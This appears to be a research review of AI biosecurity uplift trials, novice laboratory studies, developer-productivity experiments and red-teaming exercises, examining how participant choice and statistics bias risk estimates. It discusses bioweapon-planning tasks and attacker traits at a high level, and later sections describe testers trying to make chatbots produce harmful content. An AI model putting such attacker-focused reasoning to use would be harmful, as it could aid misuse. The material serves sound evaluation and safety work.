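| Reflection AI, Beam, November | 20 people without a science background: 10 with Beam, 10 with Kimi K3 | Median score of zero in both groups |

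Developers choose different participants partly because they are asking different questions. Anthropic's newer trials mostly test whether a model can replace scarce experts, while Amazon and Reflection AI were interested in people who could not otherwise pose a serious threat. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic relied mainly on red-teaming exercises and a small tabletop exercise. The card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, has its own section on biological threats, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

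In the Beam trial, participants had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using only the model they were given. Reflection AI wanted to know whether Beam would help a novice more than Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. It concluded that neither model gives novice attackers material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody worked without AI. It is also weak evidence on whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, because with ten people in a group, a single participant can decide the result.

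### Who gains the most

The same AI system can add a lot to one person's chance of success and almost nothing to another's. Suppose a task has 18 steps, like the 18 possible critical failures in the Mythos Preview trial, and a mistake at any step ruins the attempt. Suppose also that AI halves everyone's chance of a mistake at each step.

| Chance of a mistake at each step without AI | Chance of complete success without AI | Chance with AI | Gain (percentage points) |
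|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0004% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 5.4% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 15% | 40% | 25 |
| 1% | 83% | 91% | 8 |

The gain is largest for people of intermediate skill. It is small for the least skilled, who still fail with AI, and fairly small for the most skilled, who would usually have succeeded without it. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes aren't independent and AI doesn't help everyone equally. But recruits in planning trials seem to be towards the top of this table, where skill is lowest. No biologist in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete protocol, and most people in the Beam trial scored zero. Attackers who are somewhat more capable than these recruits may therefore gain more from AI than the recruits did, while much more capable attackers may gain less.

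### How recruits differ from attackers

A trial can be wrong about how often attackers would succeed with AI, or about how much AI adds to their chances. An attacker with more time, money and determination than a recruit would probably succeed more often, but some of that success would come without AI. The table gives a best guess about the error in how much AI adds, so "understates" means that attackers would probably gain more from AI than the recruits did.

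| Attackers may have | The trial probably | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger motives | Understates uplift | Low |
| More persistence | Overstates it | Low |
| More time | Overstates it, unless both groups fail | Low to moderate |
| More money | Overstates it | Low |
| Teammates | Overstates it | Low |
| Some relevant training | Understates it, if the recruits are novices | Moderate |
| More skill with AI | Understates it | Fairly high |
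| Willingness to break rules | Overstates it | Low |

The effect of skill with AI on measured uplift is the easiest to predict, because this skill can only help the group that has an AI system. An AI company's practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. The Mythos Preview trial is consistent with this. Anthropic also had the model do the task by itself five times, with some extra tools, and it averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used it. The numbers are small, but the biologists don't seem to have got more out of the model than it could produce alone.

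Researchers can screen recruits for AI skill, train them, or adjust for skill in the analysis. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance AI experience across their groups. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the recruits as skilled as an attacker who has practised for months. Recruits can also be more skilled than an attacker. Each Mythos 5 team had a skilled AI user, and a lone attacker might be much worse at using the model.

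The effect of a time limit is harder to judge. Experts who tested Mythos Preview said it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. That is a large advantage to someone with 16 hours, but a smaller one to someone with six months, who could do the reading anyway. But a five-hour trial in which everyone fails will show no uplift, even if AI would have made a difference by the second week.

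Gupta and colleagues tried to account for participants' limited time in the grading. They told graders that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and that a plan in brief bullet points could still score well if the participant could clearly have filled in the details. This is sensible, but graders have to guess what the participant would have written. It may also narrow the measured gap between the groups, since people without AI probably write shorter plans and benefit more from the leniency.

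Describing an attacker's motive to participants is easier than making them share it. Amazon's recruits each received a profile of about a page on a fictional attacker's life, radicalisation and aims. A paid recruit who has read it still has little reason to keep pressing a model after a vague answer, as a committed attacker would. This suggests that trials understate uplift, although persistence also helps an attacker without AI, especially where the model mainly saves effort. Anthropic lists persistence among the reasons planning trials are imperfect proxies.

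An attacker who can pay a chemist, or already knows one, has less need of a model's help with chemistry. Planning trials give little information about this because the money is imaginary. Amazon's chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, for example, set a budget of $7,500, and facilitators checked that the plans were consistent with it. But a team could gain more from AI than an individual if one member is good at using it and another can spot its mistakes, so it is very uncertain whether teammates make AI more or less useful to an attacker.

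Attackers can also break rules that recruits follow, for example by lying to a supplier or asking a professor for help under a false pretext. This help doesn't require AI, so it probably reduces what AI adds. Trials that use a model without safeguards have a further upward bias if the released version's safeguards mostly work, because recruits get help that an attacker would struggle to get. But recruits break rules too. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating than in a drug trial, where control participants usually can't get the drug. If control participants secretly use a chatbot, the trial understates uplift.

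Because these biases don't cancel out predictably, an uplift estimate from a planning trial could plausibly be too high or too low for attackers, and its confidence interval doesn't account for this uncertainty.

### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whether trials should focus on novices or experts. The case for novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill a very large number of people if they had the means. A country of 300 million would then contain about 300 such people, nearly all of them novices. If the country has 200,000 people with biology PhDs, the expected number among them is 0.2.

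The risk that AI adds also depends on how much it raises each group's chance of success. The success rates here are invented.

| AI raises novices' chance by | AI raises experts' chance by | Extra successes among 300 novices | Extra successes among 0.2 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 20 points | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 points | 15 points | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 points | 20 points | 0.003 | 0.04 |

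Dangerous novices outnumber dangerous experts by 1,500 to one, so novices account for more of the risk AI adds unless it raises an expert's chance of success by more than 1,500 times as much as a novice's. Even if AI raised every expert's chance from 0 to 100%, raising every novice's chance by about 0.07 percentage points would add as much risk.

No existing planning trial could detect such a small gain. If all 527 participants in a trial the size of Amazon's failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the usual 95% bound, three divided by the number of participants). At that rate, 300 dangerous novices would produce about 1.7 successes. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,500 would take about 4,500 participants with no successes. A trial in which novices fail is therefore weak evidence that experts are the bigger problem.

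The first reply is that past attackers included trained scientists. Members with graduate degrees worked on the weapons programmes of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Intent to attack may therefore be more common among experts than the example assumes. If it were 50 times as common, the example would include ten dangerous experts instead of 0.2.

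Recent misuse also involves trained people. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*; Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*).

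This evidence has a selection problem. Until recently, novices had almost no chance of building a biological weapon, so scientists would dominate the record of serious attempts even if far more novices wanted to build one. If AI removes the obstacles that stopped novices, past attempts will be a poor guide to who attacks next. The people Anthropic caught may also differ from those who avoided detection.

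The second reply is that experts will be able to use a dangerous capability before novices can, so a trial that tests only novices gives a late warning. Some evidence supports this. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25, although neither increase was statistically significant. Anthropic found that chemists with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. It also observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

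Some evidence points the other way. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one cautioned that people may simply miss a model's errors outside their own field. In a Mythos 5 tabletop exercise on protecting crops from disease, each biologist worked with an AI expert, and two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. If expertise made no difference, general teams would take the top two places one time in five, so this is weak evidence that they were better. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. The generalists all had PhDs, so the exercises provide little evidence about novices.

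Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled people from their trial because, they argue, such people can already plan or carry out an attack without AI, so including them would confuse existing ability with uplift. They also excluded people with no technical training from most of the trial, because they couldn't act on a model's guidance. The biology participants had completed at least one relevant college-level course but didn't have a degree in the field.

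Amazon's argument for excluding skilled people seems too strong. The biologists in the Mythos Preview trial had PhD-level training but no weapons expertise, and none produced a complete protocol in 16 hours, even with a very capable model, so such people clearly have room to improve. Experts in virology or weapons defence who tested the same model did reach plans they judged largely feasible, but Anthropic notes that people with that background can find a credible route to catastrophic harm anyway. The argument fits these specialists much better than it fits biologists in general.

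The example of novices and PhDs also leaves out everyone in between. Suppose that 3 million people have some training in biology, that three of them are dangerous, and that those three make mistakes at 10% of the 18 steps in the earlier calculation. AI would then add about 0.7 successes among the three. It would add about 1.7 among the 300 novices if they make mistakes at 50% of the steps, but only 0.5 if they do so at 60%. A modest change in the novices' error rate, which is unknown, therefore changes which group matters most. Testing several levels of skill is therefore sensible, and people with partial training seem to deserve more attention than they get.

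### Averages and the best performers

Most trials report an average effect, which can mislead when the harm would come from a few very capable people. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 recruits who would score 40 without help, and a plan needs 80 points to work. The first model raises everyone to 45, while the second raises five people to 90 and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is 5 points for the first model and 2.5 for the second, but only the second produces any workable plans.

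Amazon's criteria use an average, which can hide a few highly dangerous plans. For biological weapons, technical experts put the average chance that a model-assisted plan would deliver the weapon at 7%. Gupta and colleagues compared this with a threshold of 26%, the share of past biological plots in which someone used an agent. The average could mean that all 94 plans had a small chance of working, but in principle it could also mean that six or seven were certain to work and the rest were hopeless, which would be much more alarming.

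Anthropic used both kinds of benchmark in April. In the virus protocol trial, it would have considered the result notable if participants with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. In a second trial, ten biologists planned a catastrophic biological attack, and the benchmark was a single plan that graders judged both credible and substantially improved by the model. Neither trial met its benchmark. The second benchmark fits the risk better, because one successful attack could be a disaster.

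However, the result of a test of the best performer depends heavily on how many people take part. If one novice in 50 could get a workable plan out of a model, a group of ten would include at least one such person 18% of the time, and a group of 110 would do so 89% of the time. About six of the 300 dangerous novices in the earlier example could get such a plan.

The Beam trial shows how much one participant can matter. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, but one scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. The group averaged 6.6, compared with 0.4 for the Beam group, but would have averaged about 1.1 without that person. Reflection AI treated the high score as an outlier and a reason for caution about the difference between the models. That is reasonable for comparing averages, but the person who scored 56 is the most informative participant for judging the danger.

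One high score could still result from luck or a generous grader. Researchers could check by having a second expert grade the plan and giving the same participant another task. If the participant did well again, researchers might learn from the conversation logs what that person had done differently. A method that anyone could copy would be more worrying than an unusual talent, because attackers could learn it from each other.

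## Uplift trials: test tasks, laboratory work and newer models

A plan can look sound and still fail when someone tries to carry it out, so some uplift trials give participants tasks to complete instead of plans to write. Two such studies of biology novices, both from 2026, had results that look contradictory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, novices with AI were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than novices without it.

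### Two studies of novices

| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 people without a science background, and 47 with a technical background who could program | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates |
| Assignment | The 10 alternated between having AI and not having it; the 47 each had one condition, assigned at random | Random: 77 with AI and the internet, 76 with the internet only |
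| Tasks | Hard questions and programming problems from eight test sets | Five laboratory tasks, three of which made up the main outcome |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Without AI | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the three core tasks |
| With AI | Just over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed them |
| Ratio (95% interval) | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Ratio of completion rates of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

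According to the computer-based study's summary, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the difference in accuracy, which was about 3.4-fold.

The ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months and could use AI on every other task. The other 47 mostly did one long programming task each. AI improved scores on seven of the eight test sets. For the eighth, the researchers gave everyone a published paper describing the method behind the task, and people scored about the same with AI (0.53) as without it (0.58). AI may therefore have helped on the other tests partly by finding the right source.

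The study covers a wide range of questions but few people. Most of those who answered the written questions were in-person staff paid by the hour, and some participants had experience testing language models and writing prompts for them. People new to AI might have gained less.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial in the Boston area in summer 2025. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the work of reconstructing a virus. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but Active Site blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network.

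A difference in models can't explain the contrast, because both studies gave participants much the same ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Safeguards are unlikely to explain it either, because the models in the laboratory trial ran without their safety filters, and about 90% of AI users in the computer-based study showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

### Partial progress in the laboratory

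Only nine of the 153 people completed all three core tasks, so the completion rates are weak evidence about smaller benefits. Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat.

The clearest evidence that AI helped comes from growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% vs. 62.5%) and statistically significant. Comparing only people who kept attending can mislead if AI affects who drops out, but there is no sign of that here, since 64 people in each group stayed.

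Active Site then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. The researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the result as suggestive.

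They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group did better on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

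How much partial progress matters depends on what stops novices from finishing. If they mostly run out of time, those who got further in eight weeks would probably finish more often in sixteen. But if they mostly get stuck at one hard step near the end, getting through the earlier steps sooner would help them little.

### Low power and failed forecasts

Active Site had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

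The trial is therefore compatible with a modest or even a fairly large benefit, but not with what most forecasters expected. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

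If AI had given each person a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the internet group was closer. With a true rate of 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about 9% of the time. Low power can explain why the trial did not detect a small benefit, but not why the AI group fell so far short of the forecast.

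Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but people who have done laboratory work for years may find it hard to judge how difficult it is for beginners.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

One popular explanation is tacit knowledge, the skills and intuitions that people pick up from experience and struggle to put into words. Someone can answer a question about growing cells with information alone, but growing them also requires steady hands and the ability to notice when something is going wrong. If text can't convey those abilities, AI would help much more on a test than in the laboratory.

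The trial offers some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a movement should look. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a procedure in order and on time, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but think the simplest routes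 to misuse need only the basic skills, which many thousands of students acquire every year.

Most of those students have teachers, but a lone attacker may not. The laboratory trial is better evidence here because its participants had no teachers. More than half of the people without AI still learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Basic skill therefore seems to be less of an obstacle than many people assumed. However, growing cells was the easiest of the three core tasks, and hardly anyone completed all three.

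A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found beginners to be fairly capable. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure on bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed the procedure. The paper reports that the totals rose to four with AI and three without after a second attempt, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to only two without AI.

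If AI had made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour would have occurred about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such trials usually can't reach statistical significance, so they should concentrate on observing how AI helps or hinders people. That seems right for a trial with ten people, but decisions about releasing a model eventually require an estimate of how large the effect is.

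### Wrong advice

A lack of hands-on skill can't explain a mistake that a participant makes before touching any equipment. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for such mistakes in the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio carried out the work jointly.

They concentrated on one part of the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable way of joining them. This part required only reading and computing, so AI should have been good at it. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested any materials appeared to have asked for the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so the rest seemed to have failed in the laboratory work.

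The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person had used in their last attempt.

| People in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to AI | 77 |
| Requested materials for the task | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
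| Succeeded | 12 |

Thirty-one of the 60 people had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Among the 29 with a workable plan, the success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original coding implied. The models often gave wrong advice in the conversations, which partly explains the low success rate.

The 29 people may have been more capable than the others, which would make 41% too high an estimate for everyone, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper figure. The table covers only the AI group, but the effect of AI also depends on how people without it handled the same choice. Active Site found that the AI group made its first requests sooner but asked for correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. The models' errors may not have left people worse off than a web search would have, but they did stop AI from providing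 an advantage where it should have had one.

Better-informed users would have caught some of the errors. The computer-based study suggests that novices judge AI's answers badly. When they said they were 100% confident, participants with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without AI about 35%. Most participants with AI (83%) tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed.

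Novices also reject good advice. On most of the tests where the two could be compared, the best AI model working alone outscored novices who had AI, and people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice's best strategy on a test may therefore be to copy the model's answer, but in a laboratory this habit can waste weeks, because a wrong choice at the start ruins all the work that follows.

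Even a beginner can easily catch some errors. In an early version of the Los Alamos trial, a ChatGPT model that could process images and audio repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. A beginner would find it harder to notice that a piece of DNA is the wrong one.

Errors also compound when a project depends on several decisions. Even with AI, participants in the computer-based study got about 83% of the questions wrong. If a project depended on three decisions of that difficulty, the chance of getting all of them right would rise from about 0.01% without AI to 0.5% with it. Despite this roughly 40-fold improvement, in a trial with 77 people in each group there would be about a two-in-three chance that nobody in either group succeeded. Ordinary laboratory decisions are easier than these test questions, so the figures are only an illustration. But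 they show that the two studies need not conflict, because AI can greatly improve people's answers to individual questions while nearly everyone still fails to complete a project.

### Steps that neither study covers

The computer-based study left out all the physical work. Its questions also had answer keys, so participants knew that each one could be answered, whereas someone building a weapon would not know whether every problem they faced could be solved.

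The laboratory trial included both thinking and physical work, but Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants also didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. In other respects the trial was harder than real life, because participants could work only during the sessions, could not ask anyone for help and had to finish within eight weeks.

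Adding the missing steps would lower the success rate of both groups, but its effect on uplift is uncertain. Suppose that one person in ten would get through the omitted steps. If AI made no difference to that chance, the completion rates would fall to 0.5% with AI and 0.7% without, and their ratio would stay at 0.79. If AI doubled people's chances on the omitted steps, the ratio would double to about 1.6. Much of the omitted work is finding suppliers, comparing equipment and organising a project, and a chatbot could plausibly help more with these tasks than with handling cells, though neither study provides evidence on this.

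Judging whether AI makes a biological attack more likely requires both studies. The laboratory trial is closer to the real task for the steps it covers, while the computer-based study is better evidence on whether models contain the relevant information and whether novices can get it out of them.

### What the laboratory result means for newer models

By late 2026, most of the models in the trial were around a year and a half old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written prompts much better.

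The table allows a rough estimate of how much this could matter. If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. If completions of the three core tasks had risen in the same proportion, about eight people, or 11% of the AI group, would have completed them instead of four. That is higher than the internet group's 6.6%, but a trial of the same size would usually fail to detect the difference.

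This estimate could be too high, because people who had chosen wrongly may also have been clumsier, or too low, because it assumes that newer models would help with nothing else. It also treats the conversations as fixed, but a participant who gets a better answer will ask a different next question. Running old prompts through a new model therefore can't fully replace a new trial.

The null result is still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a large advantage in the laboratory over eight weeks, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. It doesn't prove that the need for manual skill will keep protecting the public as models improve, because at least part of the failure came from errors that developers have since corrected. The reanalysis doesn't show that newer models would produce substantial uplift, either. SecureBio's researchers also co-wrote the computer-based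 study, so it would be useful for others to repeat their analysis.

Tests of models working alone suggest that some weaknesses remain. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from 20 points in real research projects and asked them to decide on the next experiment. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge to choose better. An expert could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually could not. However, these were open research problems, and a person following an established procedure has fewer such decisions to make.

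Researchers can use tests of this kind to estimate cheaply how quickly a trial's result is going out of date. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* recommends recording in detail how participants use AI, identifying where it helped or misled them, and testing new models on the same points. If the gap between two models on those tests matched their gap in a trial, researchers could use the tests to judge later models without running a trial each time. Nobody has yet run enough trials to show this.

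The choice of test also matters. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing biology questions are no longer informative about what newer models can do, and that recent gains are mostly on the hardest tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that older tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while people in laboratories face failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. OpenAI's replacement has 100 tasks based on this kind of raw data.

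Forecasters expect slow progress. After learning the trial's result, they gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis appeared. If a repeat instead found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, they would raise their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%.

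### How results age

The models changed during the trials. Active Site gave its participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out, with Opus 4.1 added in the final week. In the computer-based study, Claude Opus 4 became available about halfway through, and 11% of participants used it. Adding new models as they are released makes a trial more like ordinary life, but the estimate then applies to a mixture of models that people are unlikely to use again.

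A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that four people worked on the trial for more than a year, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The author suggests running large trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was a fixed cost, so adding a group using another model would be fairly cheap.

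This schedule works only if a company can undo a release. If a later trial finds a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

If a trial finds that a model gives novices real help, later models will probably give at least as much, unless developers add stronger safeguards. But the next model may help novices even if a trial finds that the current one does not. The computer-based study's positive result is therefore more likely to hold for newer models than the laboratory trial's null result, although the size of the effect will change.

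Users also learn, so people who have used AI at work or school for several years may do better with the same model than participants in the laboratory trial did after four hours of training. In that trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph might have helped a model identify problems. Neither heavier use of AI nor more uploads predicted success at growing cells, which is some evidence against expecting a large benefit from practice. But participants chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have used it most, which would mask a benefit.

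To keep AI away from the internet-only comparison group, Active Site had to remove AI-written summaries from search engines, block chatbots and control participants' devices. Four of the 76 people still reported using AI occasionally. Such a group is the right comparison for measuring everything that AI has added, but its way of finding information is less and less like a real beginner's.

### Developers who won't work without AI

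METR's experiments on software developers show what happens when a no-AI group becomes hard to recruit. In the first, from February to June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI on. They took about 20% longer with AI, although, according to Fortune, they had expected it to speed them up.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that its results were unreliable. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. The main problem was that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others took part but held back tasks they would have hated to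 do without it.

Suppose that AI cuts the time developers need for a task by 50% for half of them and by 10% for the other half, so the average saving is 30%. Now suppose that 80% of the first group refuse to join a study that might take AI away, while only 10% of the second group refuse. Among those who join, the average saving is about 17%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after people have decided whether to join. The estimate would be correct for the participants but much too low for developers in general.

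METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who was willing to join. The time spent on each task had become hard to measure because some developers now ran several AI agents at once. Because of these problems, the change from a 20% slowdown to a possible speed-up can't measure how much the tools improved. Based on conversations with participants, METR (2026) still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

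The same thing could happen in biology. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, which was a minor restriction in 2025. If students who rely on AI become unwilling to go eight weeks without it, future trials will lose the people who are best at using it and will understate what an attacker with that skill could do.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving everyone AI and varying which model they get. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone worked on the same task, participants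 could not hold back the tasks on which they most wanted AI.

The pilot covers only one task and, like the Beam trial, can't show how either model compares with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast (1.2 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 would make them about 1.4 times as fast. This calculation also assumes that both ratios hold for the same people and tasks.

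For a company deciding whether to release a model, a comparison with what people already have is often more relevant. But if researchers compare each model only with its predecessor, they can miss a gradual increase in danger. If five successive models each multiplied a novice's chance of success by 1.3, a small trial would probably find no significant difference at any step, yet the total increase would be a factor of about 3.7. Comparing every new model with the same old one would make that growth visible. An open-weight model would be a suitable reference, because researchers can keep a copy and use it unchanged indefinitely.

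## Red-teaming exercises: paid testers and real misuse

One successful tester is enough to prove that an AI system has a fault. But developers and regulators also use red-teaming exercises to judge how common faults are or how hard they are to find, and those judgments depend on who the testers were. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming traditionally produced descriptions of weaknesses but now often produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful. Weaker testers would get a lower rate from the same system.

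### Crowd workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 American crowd workers tried to make chatbots say harmful things. Of these workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, a site for freelancers. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30.

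Pay may explain some of this. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, however long they took, and some reused one question with a few words changed. Only 115 of the 324 filled in a demographic survey. About two-thirds of those had a college degree, compared with a third of the public, and none was under 25. Some testers were much more effective than others, but the researchers had collected the data anonymously, so they could not check whether any of these traits were associated with success.

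The crowd workers made nearly 39,000 attempts, but when Anthropic's staff tested the models informally, they found successful kinds of attack that the crowd workers had not tried. None of the crowd workers' attacks involved writing harmful code, although the models' training data included Python.

Ganguli and colleagues assigned testers to models at random, which makes their comparisons between models more reliable than any single success rate. The result still depended on the measure. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger according to an automated score of harmfulness, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

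People often disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers each read a sample of 1,000 conversations, and their agreement with one another and with the original testers ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. So for insults and stereotypes, whether there is a fault at all depends partly on who is judging. The judge matters much less when an AI system makes a payment it should have refused.

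### Insiders and outsiders

Google DeepMind tried a more structured approach in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 225 testers, all living in the United States, who had 8,360 conversations in English. Each set of instructions named a rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. The researchers paid testers according to the time they spent, so testers had no reason to rush.

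About half of the attacks on each group came from its own members. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who belonged to the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 38% or 39% for other raters in the paper's tables (its text gives 30%). Belonging to the group therefore seems to have helped people recognise harm more than it helped them provoke it.

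Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied a common South Korean prejudice against graduates of universities outside Seoul. An American team would probably not have thought to test for it. Twenty students and graduates of such universities spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express this prejudice in Korean. They made 82 attempts and rated 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

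Some of the replies participants flagged were openly insulting, but the most common problem was an unstated assumption that these graduates were inferior. Participants also objected to replies that described discrimination as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it by their own efforts. Outsiders might well have accepted such replies as sympathetic or realistic, but the study included none for comparison, so it can't show how many of these faults they would have missed.

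Participants' distress also rose by about one standard deviation during the session, and they came to think that others valued their group less. For safety, the researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. This was clearly the right decision, but it excluded the people whom such replies might hurt most, so the measured distress is probably lower than it would be across the group as a whole.

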